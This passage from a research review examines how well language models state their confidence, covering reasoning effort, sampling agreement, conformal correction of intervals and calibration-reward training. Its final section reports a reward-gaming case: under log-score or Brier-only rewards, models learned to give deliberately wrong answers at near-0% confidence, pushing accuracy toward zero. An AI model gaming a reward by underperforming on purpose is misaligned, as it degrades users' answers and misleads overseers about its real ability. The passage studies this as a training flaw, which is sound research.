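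On many tables, the probabilities put the rows in a sensible order but were too high throughout or too low throughout, which is different from ordinary overconfidence. This kind of error can depend on how the researchers split the column. A median split puts about half the values on each side, so a model that gives 50% every time is calibrated on every numerical column. The most common category might cover 15% of rows or 95%, so calibration on a categorical column requires an estimate of that share.

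Good results on one column are also a poor guide to results on the next. Differences between columns of the same table accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's discrimination, and differences between tables accounted for the other 19%. Some columns are harder to predict than others, and when Ren and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the model with a conventional statistical method trained on the data, the share due to the table rose to 53%. Anyone who fills in a table with a model should therefore check calibration column by column.

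Cutting a numerical column in two throws away most of what it contains. A 90% chance of earning more than $50,000 doesn't tell us whether to expect $55,000 or $500,000. Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues (2025), in *JoLT*, keep the numbers as numbers and predict both kinds of column together. JoLT doesn't ask the model how sure it is. It reads or samples the model's probabilities:

1. The prompt contains some complete rows of the table, with column headings, followed by a row in which the last few values are missing. The model continues the text by filling them in.
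2. For a missing category, JoLT reads the token probabilities of all the possible categories and rescales them to add up to 1.
3. For a missing number, it draws many continuations and takes their median as the estimate and their spread as the range.

The model fills in the missing values one after another, so each prediction can depend on the one before:

P(first value and second value) = P(first value) × P(second value, given the first)

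In a table of wines, for example, the missing values were the alcohol content, which is a number, and a quality grade, which JoLT treats as a category. If stronger wines tend to get better grades, a high alcohol content should raise the probability of a good grade. The probabilities can change with the order of the columns, which is a weakness.

JoLT predicted the grades more accurately than two methods that don't use language models. It was also better at predicting alcohol content when the prompt contained few complete rows, but one of those methods overtook it after 20 rows and the other at 30. It did poorly without the column headings, so its advantage came from the model's prior knowledge of wine. JoLT needs token probabilities for its categories and for scoring its numbers, and the experiments used only open-weight models.

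Stated confidence usually doesn't capture how columns are related. Suppose a model gives a grade with 90% confidence and a 90% interval for alcohol, and both claims are calibrated. The chance that both are true could be anywhere from 80%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. A user who needs whole rows to be right would have to ask how likely the whole row is to be correct, or ask for the second value on the assumption that the first is correct.

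## The effect of chain-of-thought and longer reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer and a confidence. Chat models do this when given a chain-of-thought prompt, and reasoning models do it by default. Many reasoning models have an effort setting, usually low, medium or high, that controls how much they reason. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, but the two groups also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

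Reasoning can reduce overconfidence by making more answers correct or by lowering the stated confidence in wrong ones. A model that gets five of ten questions right and states 90% every time has an ECE of 0.40. If reasoning raised its score to eight out of ten and it still stated 90% every time, its ECE would fall to 0.10. If it still got only five right but stated 10% for the five wrong answers, its ECE would also be 0.10. The stated confidence would help to find the errors only in this last case, where the AUROC would be 1 instead of 0.5.

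### Better answers with the same confidence

GPT-4 is a pure example of the first effect. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, it solved 93.6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems with a step-by-step prompt and stated 100% confidence every time. Because its confidence was always 100%, its ECE equaled the share of wrong answers (0.064) and its AUROC had to be 0.5. With the plain prompt, which forbids reasoning, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.81. Reasoning therefore improved calibration but left GPT-4's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

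GPT-3.5 shows much the same thing on more kinds of question. Each cell gives the result with the plain prompt, then with chain-of-thought.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80% | 0.660 → 0.101 | 0.650 → 0.548 | 94% → 90% |
| Dates | 47% → 73% | 0.470 → 0.234 | 0.570 → 0.574 | 94% → 97% |
| StrategyQA | 66% → 68% | 0.260 → 0.220 | 0.528 → 0.598 | 92% → 90% |
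| Professional law | 46% → 52% | 0.443 → 0.397 | 0.505 → 0.522 | 90% → 91% |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.234 → 0.300 | 0.552 → 0.560 | 90% → 91% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.65 for the plain AUROC on dates and 0.37 for the law ECE with reasoning.)

The last column is this report's own calculation. When a model is overconfident at nearly every confidence level, as GPT-3.5 was, its accuracy plus its ECE roughly equals its mean confidence. That sum stayed between 90% and 97% in all ten cases, so the changes in ECE mostly reflect changes in accuracy. On business ethics, reasoning lowered accuracy by six points and raised ECE by almost seven.

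The multi-step prompt multiplies the model's confidences in the separate steps, so long solutions get lower confidence even when no step is doubtful. For example, five steps at 95% each come to 77%. Compared with ordinary chain-of-thought, the multi-step prompt lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on law from 0.37 to 0.27 but left the AUROC at 0.49. On GSM8K, it raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.22.

Chain-of-thought is still worth using on arithmetic, because a user gains far more from the extra correct answers than from a better warning about wrong ones. But a lower ECE after adding it is weak evidence that the model has become better at judging its answers.

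### Reasoning that helps to find errors

The best evidence for the second effect comes from questions where reasoning barely changes accuracy. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) controlled how long DeepSeek R1-32B, a small open-weight reasoning model, reasoned about 270 questions, some factual (from TriviaQA, MMLU and SimpleQA) and some mathematical (from GSM8K and the AIME competition). If the model started to end its reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the model reached the limit, the software cut the reasoning off and asked for an answer and a confidence.

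| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | About 220 tokens in total | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | About 220 tokens in total | 56% | 0.73 |

With reasoning, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the factual questions, although the model answered hardly any more of them correctly. Over all the questions, mean confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while mean confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. Part of the AUROC may come from telling easy trivia apart from the very hard SimpleQA questions, but the model failed to do that without reasoning.

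Podolak and Verma think reasoning works by making the model consider alternative answers. When they instead sampled ten short answers per question and measured how much these varied in meaning, they used a similar number of tokens and got AUROCs of 0.89 on facts and 0.86 on mathematics. One long chain of reasoning may do something similar in a single reply, with the model proposing several answers and then giving a percentage that summarises how well one of them held up.

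Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's answer and how uncertain that answer was. When GPT-4o mini had about 3,400 tokens of reasoning to read, its uncertainty estimates identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851). Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden internal estimate of its uncertainty to draw on and has to generate the evidence in its written reasoning.

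That conclusion seems too strong. An AUROC of 0.66 on facts without any reasoning is poor but better than chance, and the experiments on Gemma's activations found a judgement of the answer already present before the model writes its confidence. The second model could also draw on its own knowledge of the subject, and its uncertainty correlated with DeepSeek's confidence at only 0.57. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove the conclusion, because an internal signal of doubt might make a model's reasoning more hesitant, and a reader could then recover the signal from the text even though the text didn't create it.

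Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models built on the same foundations. Both kinds used the same prompt, which asked them to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical throughout, presumably by mistake, so the count is less solid than it looks.)

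The reasoning models' confidence was more reliable even when they answered fewer questions correctly. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its chat counterpart GLM-4 answered 64%, but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models at every tenth of their reasoning and asked for an answer. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more reliable as they reasoned, while the chat models' confidence showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse.

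They then tested which part of the reasoning mattered on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model that Podolak and Verma studied. They removed one element at a time, with GPT-4.1 rewriting the reasoning where necessary, and had the model answer again from the edited text.

| Reasoning that the model sees | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
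| Without the part about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Considering alternatives mattered most, and without it the ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. Reasoning explicitly about confidence added little. Deleting the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved the AUROC, because on TriviaQA the model then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right.

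Chat models can learn the same habit from examples in the prompt, so special training isn't essential, at least for short factual questions. When Yoon and colleagues gave GLM-4 three samples of R1's reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

### More confident errors

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five sets of questions and averaged the results for the two models. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning found more right answers:

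- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and the ECE fell by 5.5 points.
- On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by considerably more.

Even the GPQA result suggests that confidence rose. If the models were overconfident throughout, a 10.8-point gain in accuracy at constant confidence would have lowered the ECE by 10.8 points. The ECE fell by only about half that much, so mean confidence must have risen by about five points.

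Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude as effort went from low to high. This is a problem for someone who relies on confidence to catch errors, but the result is one-sided because the group excludes questions that more thinking helped the model get right, as well as right answers for which more thinking justified more confidence. A fairer test would compare these rises with the change in confidence on questions that the model always got right. If that confidence rose by 15 points, for example, the model would have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

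Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth's *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) is often cited for the claim that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had given each of 300 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The model overrated the scientists' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about how strongly experts believe that various substances cause cancer, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

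The model guesses how certain scientists are about a statement, but it never states how sure it is of its own guess. It could choose "high confidence" for a statement while giving itself only a 40% chance of matching the label. The study therefore doesn't measure whether a model knows when it is wrong, despite the paper's title. Short reasoning made one model overrate scientists' certainty, which matters to people who ask it about climate science, but that result isn't evidence about stated confidence as the other studies define it.

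Accuracy also changed unevenly. It rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, or ten more correct statements, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Web search raised it to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to show that models lack information more than reasoning ability, although the IPCC reports are public, so a search may have found the label next to the statement.

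### Having the model check its reasoning

Mei and colleagues propose a remedy they call introspection, which resembles self-probing except that the second session includes the reasoning as well as the answer. The model must rate the original answer and may not offer a new one. Mei and colleagues tried three prompts for the second session: a neutral one, one that asks the model to find flaws, and one that asks for flaws but omits the confidence stated in the first session.

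One question in the published version of the paper (2026) asks when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The correct answer is 1969. The model answered 1961 with 75% stated confidence, estimating from its information about the two men's careers. In the second session, it identified this reasoning as based on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%.

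The prompts that asked for flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. The neutral prompt was less reliable and raised the average ECE slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which started with the best calibration, became more overconfident, and the share of its replies with stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

A prompt that asks for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, since a model can find something to criticise in most arguments. That would improve the ECE of an overconfident model without helping to identify its errors. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the prompt helped identify errors. Lower confidence across all answers can't explain Claude's result, because its confidence went up. Perhaps rereading its own reasoning made it more confident. Leaving the reasoning out, as ordinary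 self-probing does, might give a more independent check, but no study here compares the two methods on the same answers.

### Reasoning effort and numerical intervals

The studies above mark answers as right or wrong. When a model gives an interval around a numerical estimate, more reasoning could improve the estimate itself or the model's assessment of how far off it might be.

Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from higher reasoning effort in their test of population statistics. Across the reasoning models, the coverage of 95% intervals did not change significantly between low, medium and high effort (p = 0.25), although the intervals became wider relative to the estimates (p = 0.001). They add that *OpenEstimate* also found that effort had little effect. In their own test, GPT-5.2's median error did fall, from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, but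 Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

The forecasting questions of Qin and Andriushchenko gave a more positive result. These are the coverage of 90% intervals and the mean log interval score (lower is better) when the models had background information but no search tool:

| Model | Coverage: low, medium, high | Score: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 78.4%, 76.0% | 7.43, 6.97, 7.42 |
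| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 69.7%, 72.6% | 7.45, 7.05, 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 71.4%, 72.7% | 8.35, 8.12, 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, not tested, 65.0% | 8.62, not tested, 8.29 |

Opus gained seven points of coverage, and its score improved too, so it didn't just make its intervals wider than necessary. Sonnet gained less. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, but with about 1,000 questions, a change of one or two points could be due to chance. Coverage stayed well below 90% for every model at every setting.

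Unanswered questions can distort comparisons between effort levels. In Hobor and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable reply to 88.8% of the questions at low effort because it used up its 2,000 tokens on thinking. At high effort it answered everything. Its low-effort median error therefore covers only about 45 of the 400 questions, probably the ones that were easy enough to answer quickly, so the rise from 5.9% at low effort to 24.2% at high effort is weak evidence that more thinking made the model less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had the same problem to a lesser degree. It left 21.5% of the questions unanswered at low effort and none at high effort, and its median error rose from 15.9% to 20.9%.

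The same thing can happen to coverage. Suppose a model's intervals contain the truth on 50% of 60 easy questions and 10% of 40 hard ones, regardless of effort. If it answers only the easy questions at low effort and all of them at high effort, its measured coverage will fall from 50% to 34%. Hard questions also call for wider intervals, so the average width will grow. Hobor and colleagues' finding that intervals widened without better coverage could therefore be partly due to a change in which questions the models answered. Such a change could also hide a real benefit of effort.

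Missing replies don't explain GPT-5.2's improvement. It answered slightly more questions at medium and high effort than at low effort, which should have raised its median error, but the error nearly halved. Missing replies probably don't explain Claude's gains in the forecasting test either. The published percentages for Opus and Sonnet all fit a total of 918 replies (for Opus, 600, 640 and 666 intervals that contained the truth), which suggests that the number of replies didn't change with effort. Studies can avoid the problem by comparing settings only on questions that the model answered at every setting, and by reporting missing replies separately.

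### Some reasoning and more reasoning

The studies seem to conflict largely because they compare different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma's scale starts with a model that can't reason at all, and their largest gains came from the first few hundred tokens. Mei and colleagues compare a model that reasons for a while with one that reasons for longer. Yoon and colleagues found clear benefits from reasoning, but calibration did not reliably improve when they appended "Wait," to finished reasoning to make the models continue.

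A partial repeat of Podolak and Verma's experiment supports this. In *LLM確信度推定の実証分析* (roughly, "An empirical analysis of LLM confidence estimation"), Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger relative of the 32B model. Two of their question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and the Japanese JEMHopQA, require combining two or more facts, while SciQ requires only one step. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

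| Reasoning budget (tokens) | 2WikiMultiHopQA | JEMHopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.31, 0.64 | 0.21, 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.72 | 0.25, 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.19, 0.72 | 0.26, 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.34, 0.71 | 0.19, 0.74 | 0.26, 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.37, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.70 | 0.23, 0.69 |

On the two harder sets, nearly all the improvement in ECE came within 200 tokens, and both measures were slightly worse at 1,000 tokens than at 500. Difficult mathematics would need larger budgets, but an early gain followed by a plateau is probably common.

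The SciQ column shows that results can also disagree because of the choice of metric. As the budget grew from 0 to 500 tokens, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but the ECE also rose, from 0.21 to 0.26. Researchers who measured only discrimination, as Podolak and Verma did, would report that reasoning helped, while those who measured only calibration error, as Mei and colleagues did, would report from the same replies that it hurt.

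The kind of question matters too, mainly because it determines how much reasoning can improve accuracy. Ishii and colleagues also compared a plain prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt on several chat models. On SciQ, neither accuracy nor ECE changed, averaged over four models. On multi-step questions, accuracy rose by 8 points and ECE fell by 0.09, averaged over seven combinations of model and dataset. The two changes are almost the same size, so this looks like the first effect again, in which answers improve while confidence stays about the same.

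The change in discrimination on those questions varied by model. Llama 4's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.69 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the AUROC of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on JEMHopQA, even though its accuracy improved. Ishii and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 may not have learned to express doubt because its developers don't appear to have used reinforcement learning, but this is a guess based on only one such model.

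### Exploring answers and defending one

Two chains of reasoning of the same length can affect confidence in opposite ways. Reasoning that weighs several answers contains evidence of how close the decision was, while reasoning that settles on an answer early and then only supports it contains nothing but reasons to be confident. Yoon and colleagues showed this difference fairly directly by editing a model's reasoning. When they removed the alternatives, leaving a one-sided argument, the model became much more overconfident.

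*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that longer reasoning makes a model's thinking more internally consistent, and that the model then reports higher confidence whether or not its conclusion is true. The paper sets the amount of reasoning through prompt instructions, which give less control than a token limit.

In models that answer questions about images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that the token probability of the chosen answer tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned that answer more often, even when it was wrong. When the researchers told a model to reason further and answer again, with its earlier reasoning and answer still in view, the probability of the answer rose almost to 1 after a single round, with no gain in accuracy. These are token probabilities, not stated confidence, and a model that has just given an answer is likely to repeat it anyway.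 The wording of the reasoning may also matter, since *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that particular phrases tend to raise confidence more than they should.

Committing to an answer seems to directly affect a model's stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces that confidence to internal components that respond to which answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true. In one example, a model had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect". Its confidence fell by similar amounts when the researchers replaced "architect" with the true answer, a plausible wrong answer or "board game".

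A model can't supply a missing fact by thinking for longer, but it can notice that three different years all seem plausible, or it can build a case for the first year it thought of. This would explain how reasoning can help on factual questions in one study and hurt in another. Prompts should probably ask for rival answers and for what would count against each one. Asking the model to reflect on how confident it feels did little in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

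### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to think. *CALIBER* (2026) treats this as a different quantity from confidence stated afterwards. Before thinking, the model can only estimate whether it will be able to solve the question, whereas afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has reached.

Suppose a model solves 70% of a certain kind of problem. Before thinking, it may be unable to do better than state 70% for each one. After thinking, it reaches a clear solution on 80% of the problems, and 85% of those solutions are right. It gets stuck on the other 20% and guesses, with a 10% chance of being right. If it now states 85% and 10%, its mean confidence is still 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10% = 70%, but its expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.12.

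Good reasoning should therefore spread out a model's confidence without raising the average, unless it was too low before. This gives a check that needs only one model. If average confidence rises from 70% before reasoning to 90% afterwards and 70% of the answers are right, the reasoning has made the model overconfident, even if each chain of thought looks sensible.

### Newer models

Differences between models could explain some of the conflict. o3-mini, released in January 2025, showed the clearest rise in confidence on wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, showed the clearest gain in coverage. But these models also come from different developers and were tested on different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already less affected than o3-mini in the same experiment, and GPT-5.1 gained nothing overall from high effort in the test where Opus gained most.

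On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score also improved from low effort to the standard setting but not beyond it. The newest models in these effort comparisons are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all about a year old. Anyone using a later model should test at least two effort settings on their own questions and look at accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC separately, because a change in ECE could come from any of the three.

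## Repeated sampling, recalibration and training

Three main methods can improve on a single stated confidence when it isn't reliable enough. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Statistical recalibration adds almost no computation per answer, but it needs past questions with known answers. Training also needs known answers, along with the model's weights and a lot of computing, but the trained model then states its confidence in a single reply.

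### Agreement among samples

Self-consistency is the share of sampled replies that give the chosen answer, which is usually the most common one:

self-consistency = replies that give the answer / all replies

If every reply also states a confidence, those figures can serve as weights:

weighted agreement = total confidence of the replies that give the answer / total confidence of all replies

Suppose a model answers the earlier robe question five times (the replies are invented):

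| Reply | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 85% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% |

Three of the five replies give 3, so self-consistency is 60%. Weighted agreement is higher, at 255/400, or 64%, because the replies that disagree are a little less confident on average. Only the relative sizes of the percentages matter, so weighted agreement would be 100% whether all five replies were "3, 40%" or all five were "3, 95%".

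Xiong and colleagues tested both measures in 2023. With one chain-of-thought reply and a stated confidence, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.548 on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. With five replies and self-consistency, the AUROC was 0.927. Both the number of replies and the kind of confidence changed, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. The gain was much smaller on professional law, from 0.522 to 0.656. Over five datasets, average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730 and average ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.187. A single top-K reply had a slightly better ECE (0.178) with about a fifth of the computation, but its AUROC was only 0.652.

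On GPT-4, weighting by stated confidence beat plain self-consistency on five of six datasets, but on GSM8K it lowered the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than guessing, so the two methods had the same average AUROC. Another method uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses, not the percentages. For example, if "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only guesses and Canberra comes first in four of five replies, the best-fitting probabilities are 80% and 20%. This method had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for self-consistency, and about the same AUROC.

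Sampling might be redundant for reasoning models, since one long chain of reasoning may already try several answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They compared self-consistency, the average stated confidence of the replies that gave the majority answer, and the simple average of the two. In the robe example, these would be 60%, 85% and 72.5%. The table gives their AUROCs.

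| Questions | Replies | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.713 | | |
| | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 1 | 0.738 | | |
| | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 1 | 0.685 | | |
| | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, combining stated confidence with self-consistency over two replies beat using either measure alone over eight. This is probably partly because two replies either agree or disagree, so self-consistency can only be 100% or 50%, and most comparisons between answers end in ties. Stated confidence breaks those ties. The exact weighting hardly mattered as long as both measures counted.

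The average gain in mathematics is larger than the gain for most questions, because one of the three sets, from the AIME competition, has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. Going from one reply to two with both measures raised the AUROC by 0.23 on that set, and by 0.07 and 0.09 on the two larger ones. Stated confidence was not always the better single measure. With eight replies on law questions, its AUROC was 0.594, against 0.668 for self-consistency.

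Del and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for a second pass in which the model read and judged its own reasoning. In mathematics, the best version had an AUROC of 0.738, hardly better than the 0.732 from the best way of asking for confidence with the answer. Having the model attempt the question a second time improved the AUROC much more.

The study reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the combined figure is calibrated, and there is no particular reason why it should be. Two replies of "B, 95%" would have a combined confidence of 97.5%, even if such pairs are right only 80% of the time. Anyone who wants a probability would have to recalibrate the combined figure on past answers.

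### Agreement among numerical estimates

Repeated replies can agree on an exact numerical answer but rarely on an estimate. Suppose five replies put the area of Iceland at 98,000, 100,000, 102,500, 103,000 and 140,000 square kilometres. No two match, so self-consistency is 20%, the same as if the estimates differed by factors of ten.

One solution is to count estimates within a tolerance of the median. The median here is 102,500, and four of the five estimates are within 5% of it, so the agreement is 80%. As with stated confidence, the questioner has to choose the tolerance in advance.

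The other solution is to turn the samples into an interval. Epstein and colleagues describe using the 5th and 95th percentiles of many estimates as the bounds of a 90% interval. With only five estimates, the best available range runs from the lowest to the highest. If the true value behaved like another sample, this range would contain it 67% of the time, by the earlier formula for the range of n examples.

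A range that covers a model's samples may still miss the truth. For example, a model that has learned a wrong figure for Iceland might repeat it in all five samples. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Del and colleagues tested estimates, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Recalibrating intervals with past errors

If a model's intervals have been too narrow in the past, one can measure by how much and widen the next ones. Split conformal prediction does this in a way that guarantees average coverage under one assumption. Epstein and colleagues use the following version:

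1. Collect intervals from the model for n questions with known answers.
2. Give each interval an error score, the larger of (lower bound − truth) and (truth − upper bound). The score is positive if the truth is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Subtract that score from the lower bound of every new interval and add it to the upper bound.

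Suppose a model has given 90% intervals for the average July temperature of 19 cities, with these sorted scores in degrees:

−3.1, −2.8, −2.5, −2.2, −2.0, −1.7, −1.5, −1.2, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.3, 1.9, 2.6, 3.4, **4.5**, 7.0

Eleven scores are negative, so only 58% of the intervals contained the truth. For 90% coverage, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 4.5. If the model gives 14 to 18 °C for a new city, the corrected interval is 9.5 to 22.5 °C.

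The correction uses the 18th smallest of the 19 old scores because the new city's score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places relative to them. The corrected interval contains the truth if the new score falls in one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. By the same formula, 90% intervals need at least 9 past answers, 95% intervals need 19 and 99% intervals need 99. If the model's intervals had been too wide, the chosen score would be negative and the correction would narrow them.

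On FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues' order-of-magnitude questions, the correction brought coverage close to the requested level. It also improved the interval score (lower is better), so the extra width was worth its cost. These are averages over three models:

| Level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

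The drawback is that every interval gets the same extra width. At the 99% level with 500 past questions, k is 496, so the correction equals the fifth-largest error. A few questions on which the model was wrong by many powers of ten therefore determine how much wider the interval for an easy question becomes.

Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to each interval's width because their population statistics ranged from percentages to salaries. They divided each estimate's error by the width of its interval, found the score q as above, and replaced each interval with the estimate plus or minus q times the width. If q is 2, an estimate of 22 with an interval of 20 to 24 gets a new interval of 14 to 30. This preserves the model's distinctions between easy and hard questions, but an interval of zero width, such as "3 to 3", remains at zero width however wrong the estimate is.

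Before the correction, the models' 95% intervals contained at most 44% of the true values. Afterwards, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. But Hobor and colleagues fitted each correction on 30% of a combination's replies, which came to at most 30 questions. With 19 to 38 past answers and a 95% target, k equals n, so q comes from the worst error. One absurd estimate among the 30 could therefore make all the other intervals uselessly wide.

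Categorical answers can get the same guarantee if the model gives a probability for every option. The error score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.85, the corrected reply lists all options with a probability of at least 15%. This list should contain the right answer 90% of the time. In a table with both categorical and numerical columns, each categorical column would have a list of possible values and each numerical column a range.

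### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument about the 20 places assumes exchangeability, which means that the new question could equally well have been any of the old ones. This holds when all the questions are drawn at random from one pool. It fails if the old questions are about European cities and the new one is about Antarctica, and it can also fail if the model is replaced by a new version or the prompt is reworded.

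Even when the assumption holds, coverage is guaranteed only on average. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, 90% coverage could mean 100% on the easy ones and 80% on the hard ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish how reliable any single interval is, and a user who checks only the most surprising answers may find much lower coverage.

For a table, this is a reason to fit a separate correction for each column, as long as each has enough known values. Hobor and colleagues similarly fitted each dataset separately, so their results show that the correction works on more questions of the same kind, but not whether one learned from job statistics would work on health statistics.

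### Rewarding accurate confidence

Recalibration changes the numbers after the model has stated them, whereas training can change what the model states. This training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever received a high reward. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

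Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

reward = z − (q − z)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is:

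p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can maximize the reward without trading accuracy for calibration.

This doesn't work with every proper score. Suppose we replace the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, so that a right answer scores 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right and it honestly states 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

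*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests several rewards on a task where the untrained model was right 11.4% of the time. Rewarding only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score drove accuracy almost to zero, because the model learned to give wrong answers with close to 0% confidence. Rewarding only correctness raised accuracy to 21.3%. The RLCR reward raised accuracy to 18.9% and cut the ECE from 0.455 to 0.193, but the AUROC rose only from 0.801 to 0.810.

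The problem doesn't arise when a model only states the probability of a given event, because the model can't make the event less likely. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that training on any of several proper scores, including the logarithmic one, lowered both the Brier score and the ECE on 965 new forecasting questions.

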